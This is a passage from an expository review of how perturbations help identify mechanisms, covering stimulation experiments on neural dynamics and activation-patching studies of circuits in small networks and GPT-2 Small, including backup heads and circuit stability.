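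The result also depends on setting small entries in *B* to zero during training. The mask is 0 wherever *B* sends any input, so small spurious entries make a pulse appear to hit variables that it misses. When Tolle and colleagues skipped this step for the FitzHugh-Nagumo system, a standard two-variable model of a neuron's firing, latent accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.74.

### A monkey and a patient

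Tolle and colleagues then used recordings from the prefrontal cortex of one macaque, made with 96 electrodes, 12 of which also delivered stimulation. The data consisted of 685 trials with stimulation and 686 without, from 14 sessions. Nobody knows the true latent variables of a brain, so the recordings themselves were the only possible test.

Reconstruction accuracy measures how well a model reproduces a trial after an encoder has read the whole trial. Rollout accuracy is a harder test because the encoder reads only the activity before stimulation, and the model must predict the trial from its dynamics and the known pulses. Both are correlations with the real recordings on held-out trials. The nonlinear model reconstructed trials better than the linear one, both with and without stimulation. It was also significantly better at rollouts, but only on trials with stimulation. Tolle and colleagues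 conclude that nonlinear dynamics matter most for predicting evoked responses.

The human data came from one epilepsy patient, with 99 recording channels, 50 stimulation sites and 423 single-pulse trials. Tolle and colleagues withheld all ten trials from one site in the right hippocampus. To predict responses there, they trained a small network to compute each site's column of *B* from its coordinates. At the withheld site, rollout accuracy was 0.71 for the nonlinear model and 0.37 for the linear one.

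The theory does not cover this prediction, because data from the trained sites do not constrain the column of *B* for an untrained site. The prediction relies on nearby sites having similar effects, and the nearest trained site was only 3.5 millimetres away. Tolle and colleagues present the prediction as a proof of concept.

The model's good predictions are weak evidence that it found the real latent variables. Full identification requires the pulses to separate every pair of latent variables, but they separated only about 44% of pairs in the fitted human model and 93% in the macaque model. Both estimates come from the fitted *B*, which may be wrong. No one has shown that electrical stimulation is a hard intervention, which would cut a latent variable off from its past. Tolle and colleagues suggest that optogenetic silencing, which uses light to suppress neurons, may come closer.

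### Choosing the pulses

The theorems assume unlimited data, but an experimenter has a limited number of pulses and must decide how to use them. Tolle and colleagues returned to the simulated bistable system to compare protocols. When they raised the number of training pulses from zero to about 600, latent accuracy rose steadily from near chance to near its maximum. The score at zero makes passive data look worse than it is, because every test trial included pulses and a model trained without any could not have learned *B*. The steady rise as pulses were added is better evidence that they help.

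They then held the expected number of pulses fixed and varied the pulses' amplitude and timing. Varying the amplitude helped most (*d* = 1.86, where *d* is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation). Irregular timing also helped (*d* = 0.71). The worst protocol gave identical pulses at regular intervals. The same trends appeared for the point attractor and the line attractor.

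Identical pulses keep returning a latent variable to nearly the same value, so the model learns little about the rest of the state space. In the bistable system, the pulses also share a sign, so each channel always pushes towards the same side. The effect of timing is less clear, because the regular protocol also stimulated the channels in a fixed order while the irregular one chose them at random. Part of the irregular protocol's benefit may come from the random order.

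Reconstruction accuracy stayed near its maximum even when the recovered dynamics were wrong. An encoder that receives a whole trial as input can pass on enough information to reproduce it, whatever the model's dynamics. Rollout accuracy closely tracked latent accuracy, so it is a better check than reconstruction accuracy for real recordings.

An experimenter can also choose each pulse based on earlier responses. Wagenmaker, Mi and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics*, using a laser system that activates chosen groups of neurons. They worked with recordings of 500 to 700 neurons at a time in mouse motor cortex. They aimed to estimate a matrix *H* that converts a pattern of stimulation *u* into each neuron's total response, *H*·*u*.

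If *H* has low rank *r*, only *r* independent directions of stimulation produce any response, and stimulation at right angles to all of them produces none. Write *V* for the matrix of the *r* responsive directions, *d* for the number of neurons, and Σ for the sum of the products *u*·*u*ᵀ over all trials, which is the excitation matrix again. The leading term in their bound on the squared error is then

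(*d* − *r*)·tr((*V*ᵀΣ*V*)⁻¹) + *r*·tr(Σ⁻¹)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term is small if the stimulation puts a lot of energy into the responsive directions, and the second if it covers all directions. With 663 neurons and rank 35, the weights are 628 and 35, so most of the stimulation should go into the responsive directions.

The experimenter doesn't know those directions at the start, so the method alternates between estimating *H* and choosing the next batch of patterns. Half of each batch is aimed at the estimated directions, and the other half is spread over all directions to guard against a poor early estimate.

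In simulators fitted to the mouse recordings, the method needed 1.5 to 2 times fewer trials than random or uniform stimulation on three of the four datasets. Wagenmaker and colleagues also tested it on the real trials by letting it choose the order in which a model received them. In many cases it needed up to two times fewer trials than random choice, but in the worst case it did no better. It could choose only from the 100 patterns already in each dataset, so it might need even fewer trials in a live experiment, which they did not run. Their models were linear. A nonlinear recurrent network predicted these recordings less well, possibly because it was harder to tune, so the advantage of nonlinear models in the macaque may not hold for every circuit.

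### Training on perturbed systems

When data from one brain are scarce, a model might learn from many others first. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, simulated this with bistable systems of one variable, whose average rate of change, or drift, is

−(*a*·*x*³ − *c*·*x* − *d*) + *b*·*u*

Here *c* and *d* shape the two resting states, and *b*, the input gain, sets how strongly the input *u* moves the system. As in the earlier one-state example of excitation, recordings made without input can't reveal *b*. Both *b* and the shape of the resting states vary from system to system.

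They trained two identical neural networks to predict the drift of 60 such systems, one on passive trajectories and the other on trajectories with pulses. They then froze the networks and adapted only three numbers to each of 20 new systems. With just two to five drift values from a new system, the network trained on pulses predicted responses to a new pulse much better than the passive network did. Adapting all the passive network's weights narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

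Pulses change both the inputs a network receives and the states a system visits. To separate these effects, García Alanis and colleagues trained one network on varied inputs at passively visited states, and another on the states that pulses reach, with the input set to zero. With two drift values per new system, the average error in the drift under input was 1.61 for the first network and 3.12 for the second, and the first had the lower error in all five runs. The direction of this result is unsurprising, since the second network was trained without input. Varied inputs gave no such advantage in recovering the shape of the resting states, which doesn't depend on *b*. Combining both kinds of data worked best.

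The benefit appeared only with very small samples. A cubic formula of the correct form, fitted to each new system from scratch, performed as well with eight drift values. The networks were also given exact drift values and direct access to the state, so the simulation doesn't test whether the approach would work with noisy brain recordings.

### Too little stimulation and too much

Stimulation also disturbs the activity the experimenter wants to understand. In *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, Simeon (2026) studied this trade-off in simulated networks of 12 neurons. An internal rhythm generator drove each network, and the stimulation was random noise of adjustable strength. Simeon estimated the weights from the covariances between neurons' activities, measuring a different subset of neurons in each session.

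When each session measured two thirds or more of the neurons, the error without stimulation was above 4, compared with 0.54 for a chance-level guess. The internal rhythm excited only some patterns of activity, which left the covariance matrix nearly singular, and inverting such a matrix greatly magnifies small errors. Moderate stimulation cut the error to about 0.03, but beyond roughly four times that strength, the estimates began to worsen. When each session measured only a third of the neurons, the strength of stimulation made little difference.

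Simeon measured the error in the weights but not how far the activity departed from its natural pattern, so the experiment does not show how much natural activity is disrupted for a given improvement in the weight estimates. The best stimulation strength would probably differ for other estimation methods, because this one treats each neuron as linear and strong stimulation saturates the neurons' output.

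Brief pulses may ease the trade-off. In Tolle and colleagues' decision-making simulations, pulses lasted a quarter of a second and arrived every 1.3 seconds on average, so the system ran unperturbed about four fifths of the time. Latent accuracy was still rising at the highest pulse rate they tried.

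## Many explanations that fit one small network

Experimenters who study brains can record only some of the neurons and can't be sure what the pulses they apply do. Artificial networks have neither problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this full access is enough to settle how a network works, using networks so small that a computer could go through the candidate explanations one by one.

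Their main example computes XOR, a logical function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation has to say which logic gates the network uses on the way to XOR and which neurons compute them. For example, XOR is 1 when OR and NAND are both 1. (OR is 1 unless both inputs are 0, and NAND is 1 unless both inputs are 1.)

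Researchers search for such explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first strategy, they find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its neurons. In the algorithm-first strategy, they propose an algorithm and then look for neurons that carry its intermediate results.

For the circuit-first strategy, Méloux and colleagues ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and kept the circuits that made no errors. They then tried to label every neuron in these circuits with a logic gate. A label was accepted if some cut-off separated the neuron's activations when the gate should output 0 from its activations when the gate should output 1. For the algorithm-first strategy, they used a measure based on activation patching.

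### Interchange intervention accuracy

A made-up network shows how the measure works. Its inputs *A* and *B* are each 0 or 1. Hidden units *u* and *v* both compute *A* OR *B*, and unit *w* computes *A* + *B*. The network outputs 1 if *u* + *v* − *w* is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. This sum is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are 1. The network therefore computes XOR.

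The proposed algorithm computes *P* = *A* OR *B* and *Q* = *A* NAND *B*, then outputs *P* AND *Q*. Suppose we claim that *u* represents *P* and *w* represents *Q*, where *w* = 0 or 1 means *Q* = 1 and *w* = 2 means *Q* = 0.

To test the claim about *P*, we pick two inputs, a base and a source. We run the algorithm and the network on the source and record the values of *P* and *u*. Then we run both on the base, but with *P* and *u* set to their source values. If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0), the algorithm has *P* = 1 from the source and *Q* = 1 from the base, so it outputs 1. The network has *u* = 1, *v* = 0 and *w* = 0, and it also outputs 1.

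Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of base-source pairs on which the two outputs agree. Here they agree on all 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, so the accuracy for *P* is 1. The accuracy is also 1 for the claim that *w* carries *Q*.

Unlike a probe, this measure gives a lower score to a unit that has no effect on the output. If a fourth unit computed *A* OR *B* but had an outgoing weight of zero, its accuracy would be only 11/16. (The score is still fairly high because on 11 of the 16 pairs, changing *P* makes no difference to the algorithm's output either.)

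### What passed

Méloux and colleagues report full searches of two XOR networks of the same shape. In one they tried two algorithms by hand, and in the other they tried all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth.

| | XOR network 1 | XOR network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR by themselves | 85 | 59 |
| Gate-by-gate interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Algorithms tried | 2 | 56 |
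| Algorithms with perfect accuracy somewhere | 2 | 4 |
| Ways of placing those algorithms in the network | 159 | 12 |

Wider networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm placement. Networks that had to compute up to four functions at once had fewer explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity.

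Some of this variety is trivial. One of the four formulas that passed in network 2 is OR AND NAND. Another is NOT (AND OR NOR), where NOR is the opposite of OR. The second is the first with 0 and 1 swapped in both intermediate results, and it fits the same neurons. The other two formulas are related in the same way. If we ignore such relabelling, as the usual definition of identifiability does, the four formulas reduce to two and the 12 placements to six.

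### Why several explanations pass

The gate labels are based only on observation, and many of them differ only in states that the network never reaches. In one circuit of network 2, the output neuron takes input from two neurons, *p* and *q*. In one interpretation, *p* is 1 when the two inputs are equal, *q* is their NAND, and the output is NOT *p*. Another interpretation labels *p* and *q* the same way but labels the output *q* AND NOT *p*. The two output labels give different results only if *p* and *q* are both 0. No input produces that state, because *p* is 0 only when the inputs differ, and their NAND is then 1. Inputs therefore can't distinguish the labels, just as they couldn't distinguish networks A and B, but an intervention that puts both neurons in their 0 state could.

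Other labels differ because the neurons take more than two values. One neuron in the first layer has a high activation when both inputs are 0, a lower one when one input is 1 and the lowest when both are. It therefore computes NAND if the cut-off is low and NOR if it is higher. Both labels are true, and an explanation would not need to choose between them if it could say that the neuron roughly counts how many inputs are 1.

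Running a circuit by itself is an intervention, because it deletes the rest of the network. It shows that the circuit is sufficient, but not that the network needs it. For example, a relative of networks A and B outputs the larger of *h*1 and *h*2, which are equal on every input. Each unit alone is a perfect circuit, and neither is simpler. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, while setting both to 0 changes it. Either unit is therefore enough, and it would be a mistake to pick one as the network's only circuit.

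*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, where many models fit the same data. It recommends more targeted interventions for overdetermination and a narrower class of allowed explanations for underspecification.

Interchange interventions can also leave ambiguity, because each one replaces a single variable. In the made-up network, the claim that *v* carries *P* also has an accuracy of 1. Méloux and colleagues found the same pattern in network 2, where NAND fits one neuron and OR fits either of two others.

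Replacing *P* and *Q* together resolves the made-up case. With (0, 0) still as the base and both values taken from (1, 0), the algorithm has *P* = 1 and *Q* = 1, so it outputs 1. If *u* carries *P*, the network has *u* = 1, *v* = 0 and *w* = 1, so it outputs 0 and the claim about *u* fails. The claim about *v* fails for the same reason. The outputs agree for every combination only if *u* and *v* carry *P* jointly, so that we patch both.

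Anyone can work out this network's response to any intervention, so nothing in it was hidden. A stronger test answered the open question of which shorter description is faithful to it. Méloux and colleagues define accuracy for one variable at a time, so their counts don't show how many explanations would still hold if several variables were replaced at once.

### Trying to break a tie between two circuits

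A series of posts on an online forum is about how to choose among circuits that all compute XOR correctly. The experimenters trained a small network with two hidden layers and compared its two best subcircuits, numbers 34 and 44, with the full network.

The experimenters first tested only inputs and outputs. Adding noise to the inputs made all the subcircuits sometimes disagree with the full network, but it hardly separated the top two. Unusual inputs, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), didn't separate them clearly either. When the experimenters trained the network without noise, the tests showed clearer differences but gave contradictory rankings, because one subcircuit did better with noise and another with unusual inputs.

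The researchers then set neurons to chosen values. When a subcircuit shared those neurons with the full network, they made the same change in both and compared the effects. Circuit 34 followed the full network slightly more closely than circuit 44 when the values were in the normal range. When the values were far outside that range, most subcircuits passed, so the test was useless for choosing among them. This is probably because the units saturate, which puts every circuit in the same flat region.

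If a subcircuit explains the behaviour, changing neurons outside it should have little effect. Both circuits passed this test when those neurons were set to normal values, but every subcircuit failed when they were set to extreme values. The extreme test is hard to interpret because the network never reaches such states by itself. Circuit 34 had the better average over the four tests, but its lead came mainly from one small difference in one network, and the experimenters were not fully convinced.

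In a final set of tests, the experimenters patched whole groups of neurons between runs. Several subcircuits scored perfectly when the experimenters patched the subcircuit itself, but only circuit 34 had the top score when they patched everything outside the subcircuit instead. But all the versions of circuit 34 with the same neurons and different connections still tied, which is probably unavoidable with this method because they receive the same patches.

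### Larger models

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may not represent language models. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract several and compare them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and used an automated search that removes the connections that have the least effect when patched.

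The circuits differed between bands and between repeated searches within one band. But connections found in only one band's circuit also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search therefore seems to pick one of many interchangeable subsets of the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues also ran their method on small models known to use two separate mechanisms, and it detected the difference. The null result on word frequency is therefore probably not due to the method being too insensitive.

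This suggests that a count of circuits can overstate the number of rival explanations, though not always. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied smaller groups of neurons in three language models. He gave the models two-step questions, such as one asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, which has the intermediate answer France and the final answer Paris. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the preference.

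These subsets need not be separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so if 12 neurons together have much more effect than is needed to change the model's answer, two smaller groups may each have just enough. Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident in its original answer (13 of 15 questions, against 4 of 13 when it was more confident), although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

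### Stricter criteria or a more modest goal

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out. They suggest moving closer to full causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for all of a network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly requires an explanation to match the network's outputs and its causal structure at every stage. Replacing *P* and *Q* together is a small example of such a stricter test.

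Even strict criteria won't leave exactly one explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, and that a circuit is always a faithful but useless interpretation of itself. The criteria can also conflict. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a circuit cannot always be faithful, complete and minimal at once.

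Another response is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation predicts what the network does and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but predict the same experimental results. However, some of the explanations that passed their tests make different predictions. "*u* carries *P*" and "*u* and *v* carry *P* jointly" disagree about the joint replacement, and anyone who deletes *v* because they believe the first will break the network. The pragmatic response therefore works only if researchers say which interventions their explanation should predict. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this, treating an explanation as a simplified model fitted to a stated set of causal questions. It also recommends reporting uncertainty and comparing findings with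 those from randomised networks.

### Does stating assumptions help?

Lin and Liu argue that authors should state their assumptions, and complain that papers treat a good score, such as a high interchange intervention accuracy, as if it identified a mechanism. In their smaller audit of ten papers, coded by one person, five papers treated a score this way, three partly did, and two, both critiques of existing methods, distinguished a good score from an identified mechanism. None of the ten included a test that could have falsified its assumptions, though three included a partial check of how sensitive their results were.

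Of the 30 papers in the larger sample, 19 or 26 substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two coders. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. They did not read the full papers, so these figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

If disclosure were required, an author who claims that *u* carries *P* in the made-up network would have to state that *P* affects the output only through *u*. Testing this means patching *v*, which changes the output, so the claim fails.

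Lin and Liu's proposal helps less with the two labels for the output neuron in network 2. An author could state that the label NOT *p* applies only to states that real inputs produce. This would be honest, but *q* AND NOT *p* would fit just as well. The proposal also requires authors only to test one of their core assumptions, or to say what would count against it, so a doubtful assumption could go untested.

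Disclosure therefore shows readers where an explanation depends on a choice, but removing that dependence takes a further intervention or a narrower claim. Lin and Liu don't promise more than this. They took the idea from econometrics and note that the same norm has not ended disputes about identification there.

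## Patching the components of GPT-2 that choose the right name

Lin and Liu want authors to state their assumptions, including that patching does not activate a normally dormant pathway. That assumption fails in the circuit that researchers most often use to test patching methods. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this circuit in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, in *Interpretability in the Wild*.

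The task is to supply the missing last word of a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, the indirect object. A simple way to find it is to list the names, remove the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. GPT-2 Small gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the repeated name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

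### Tracing the circuit

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. At every word, an attention head assigns a weight to that word and each word before it. These weights are the head's attention pattern, and the head "attends to" the words with large weights. It then adds information from those words to the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

Patching needs two prompts. The clean prompt is the sentence about Mary and John. The corrupted prompt has the same wording but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", so no name occurs twice and Mary does not appear. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, then reruns the clean prompt with one head's output replaced by its output from the corrupted run. If the gap between Mary's score and John's shrinks, the head's original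 output contributed to that gap.

Wang and colleagues mostly used a variant called path patching, which changes what a head sends along one route and holds all the other heads at their clean values. They began with the direct route from each head to the output. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, counting from zero) shrank the gap sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 widened it. They then looked for the heads that influence these, working backwards to the names, and identified 26 heads in seven groups.

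| Group | Heads | Attention | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | To the preceding word | Mark the word after the first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that John is repeated, and where |
| Induction | 4 | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | From the last word to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from John |
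| Name mover | 3 | From the last word to "Mary" | Raise Mary's score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower Mary's score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Varied | Raise Mary's score if the name movers are missing |

Attention patterns alone would have suggested some of these roles, but they show only where a head reads from, not what it does with the information. The name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name, which suggests that they copy it. The negative name movers attend to the same names but have the opposite effect on the output.

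The attention patterns of the induction heads could also mislead. Induction heads usually continue repeated text by raising the score of B after "A B … A". Here they have the same attention pattern but a different function. When Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads from sentences with different names in the same positions, the gap hardly changed. Altering the position signal reduced the gap by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. These heads therefore pass on the position of the repeated name rather than its identity.

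The S-inhibition heads send both kinds of information. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs in which the position signal, the name signal or both were wrong, and found that the gap was roughly

2.31·*p* + 0.99·*t*

Here *p* is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it is reversed. Similarly, *t* is 1 if the name signal is right, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed. When both signals were reversed, the measured gap was −3.16, so the model preferred John almost as strongly as it had preferred Mary.

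Because the circuit relies on detecting repeated names, the model should struggle when both names are repeated. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John did not hurt performance. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

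### Removing a component or restoring it

Patching can run in either direction, and the two directions measure different things. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run, while denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run.

In this example, two units, *h*1 and *h*2, are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. The table shows the output after patching *h*1 alone.

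| Output | Clean run | Corrupted run | *h*1 noised | *h*1 denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(*h*1, *h*2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *h*1·*h*2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (*h*1 + *h*2)/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the output is the larger of the two, noising *h*1 changes nothing, which suggests that *h*1 is irrelevant, but denoising it restores everything, which suggests that *h*1 is solely responsible for the output. If the output is the product, noising *h*1 destroys the output and denoising it restores nothing. The two methods agree only in the last row, where the units' effects add up. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes the same point with OR and AND gates. Noising tests whether a component is necessary when everything else is intact, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient when everything else is corrupted. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore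 proposes combining the two methods.

### Heads that compensate for missing heads

Wang and colleagues encountered the case in the first row of this table when they knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over corrupted prompts. They expected the model to fail, but the gap between the names shrank by only 5% because other heads had begun to write the right name. Of the heads not already assigned to a group, they called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers.

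Attention patterns would not have been enough to identify the backups. Four of them behave much like name movers, but two attend equally to both names, and the remaining two attend mainly to the first or the second "John".

A circuit can also do well on the usual test without backup or negative heads. The 26-head circuit reproduced 87% of the model's gap by itself, but a smaller version without those heads came closer, within 0.1 of the full 3.56. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and checks whether the two still behave alike. Their circuit passed when they removed heads at random or by group. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, the gaps of the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, so the circuit still lacked something important.

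*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains part of the compensation by studying negative name mover 10.7 on ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. This behavior accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. On the name task, it lowers the score of the right name, because the name movers are copying that name from earlier in the text.

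Suppose the name movers add 3 to the gap and the negative heads respond by subtracting 1. Removing the name movers then lowers the gap by 2 rather than 3, because the negative heads have nothing left to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation on this task to the two negative heads. Most of the rest must come from heads that start writing the name.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Dropout can't be the full explanation, because McDougall and colleagues found evidence of copy suppression in models trained without it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports compensation on ordinary text too, in models of several sizes and families, though it was usually incomplete.

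### Finding a dormant backup

No method that tests components one at a time in the intact model can detect a completely dormant backup. Suppose a network's output is *h* + *b* + *n*, where *h* is normally 1, *b* is 1 − *h*, and *n* is always 0. In the intact network, *b* and *n* are both 0, the output is equally sensitive to both, and deleting either changes nothing. If we set *h* to 0, *b* becomes 1 and the output stays at 1. Also deleting *b* then changes the output to 0, while deleting *n* still has no effect.

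*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a search method. The researcher chooses a set of primary components. The method measures how much ablating each remaining component changes the output, with and without the primary set, and ranks these components by how much their effect grows when the primary set is removed.

With the three name movers as the primary set, the method ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94.1% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 66.5% of the time. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, gave about 40%, no better than chance. The backups therefore appear when these particular heads are missing, not after any equally harmful removal.

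The comparison is biased towards the new method, because Wang and colleagues had picked the eight backups by their effects after a similar removal. A further test avoids this problem. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and fixed the outputs of the heads their method had selected at their normal values, so that those heads could not compensate. The gap then fell sharply. The researcher must still supply the right primary set, so the method can complete a partly known circuit but can't find one from scratch.

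### What ranking heads one at a time misses

Most studies now patch components one at a time, rank them by effect and keep the top of the list. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out what such a ranking measures, using mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes it takes. Write *Y*(prompt, source) for the gap between the names, where the first entry is the prompt and the second is the run that supplies the head's output. Then

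indirect effect = *Y*(clean, clean) − *Y*(clean, corrupted)

pure indirect effect = *Y*(corrupted, clean) − *Y*(corrupted, corrupted)

interaction = indirect effect − pure indirect effect

The first line is noising and the second is denoising. The interaction is how much the head's effect depends on the state of everything else. It is −1 for the maximum of two units, because the indirect effect is 0 and the pure indirect effect is 1, and it is +1 for the product. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the rest of the network is linear over the range that the patches cover. Otherwise, its size depends on how much the head changes between the two prompts, how much everything else changes, and how curved the rest of the network is over that range.

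They measured all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. A rank of 1 means that the head helps the right name most.

| Head | Group | Indirect effect (rank) | Pure indirect effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.29 (12) | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.47 (142) | 1.09 (2) | −1.56 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.21 (1) | −0.02 (133) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.08 (2) | 0.02 (19) | 1.06 |
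| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 (144) | −1.61 (144) | 0.37 |

Noising ranks head 9.6 third from the bottom, although the head copies the right name and path patching had found that it helps. The results probably differ because path patching freezes the other heads, whereas ordinary noising lets later heads compensate.

Denoising ranks the name movers first but misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Only one of the nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads ranks in the top 26. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name to detect. It also doesn't contain "Mary", so a head that steers the name movers towards that name's position can't raise the score for "Mary".

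The interaction term does not reliably detect backup heads. It is negative for the four backup heads that resemble name movers, which looks like redundancy. But when Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the effects of three of these four barely changed. The effect of head 10.2, whose interaction term is close to zero, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 went from harming the right name (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24), and these changes were visible only when heads were removed together.

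The same is true of larger groups. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the gap by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The effect of the other 118 heads therefore depends on the circuit, since they favour the right name when it is present and the wrong one when it is absent.

On a different task, testing components separately understates their joint effect, which is the opposite error. GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating one of its early feedforward layers lowered the relevant score difference by 0.37, and ablating another lowered it by 0.52. Ablating both lowered it by 1.11, more than the sum of 0.89, because each layer partly compensates when the other is ablated.

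Researchers can reduce interactions by choosing clean and corrupted prompts that are very similar. Using a corrupted prompt that only swapped Mary and John raised the correlation between the noising and denoising rankings from 0.51 to 0.92, but it also pushed all four induction heads out of the top 26 for noising. Close agreement between the two methods can therefore mean that the prompts no longer test part of the circuit.

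### How stable the circuits are

The results above are averages over many prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the pure indirect effect varied so much between prompts that its standard deviation exceeded its average. The averages are still precise with 1,000 prompt pairs, but many studies use less data and faster approximations.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 Small varies across prompts. When they computed the effects exactly, the standard deviation was typically about half the average effect. With edge attribution patching, a popular shortcut that estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

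They then reran automated circuit searches on altered data, using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in at least one, a measure called the Jaccard index. Resampling the prompts with replacement gave an average of 0.561, which means two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Newly generated prompts gave 0.790 and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799.

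This gap is odd, because new prompts should vary at least as much as resamples of old ones. The low figure may be partly due to resampling, which repeats some prompts and omits others. The higher figures probably better predict what another team would find with its own prompts.

Changing the analysis had much larger effects. In one Llama model, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the task of naming a later year. Their Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that they shared only 3 connections, yet each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. On the name task, the circuits from two other settings had an index of 0.071, but this is weaker evidence because neither circuit explained the model well: both disagreed with it on 69% of prompts.

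Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They caution that instability doesn't prove that several explanations fit equally well, since some of it may come from small samples or poor approximations. Stability wouldn't prove that an explanation is unique either, because a search that always picks the same one of several interchangeable circuits would score perfectly.

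### Certifying a patching result

Researchers often watch results as they come in, stop when the evidence looks good, or concentrate on cases where an explanation seems to fail. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals don't account for this, because every extra look is another chance to stop on a lucky result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces them with confidence sequences, which have at least a 95% chance of containing the true average at every sample size at once.

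The researcher must first state which prompts and interventions the claim covers, and then choose a score between 0 and 1. For patching, Asiaee uses the share of the clean behaviour that denoising restores:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

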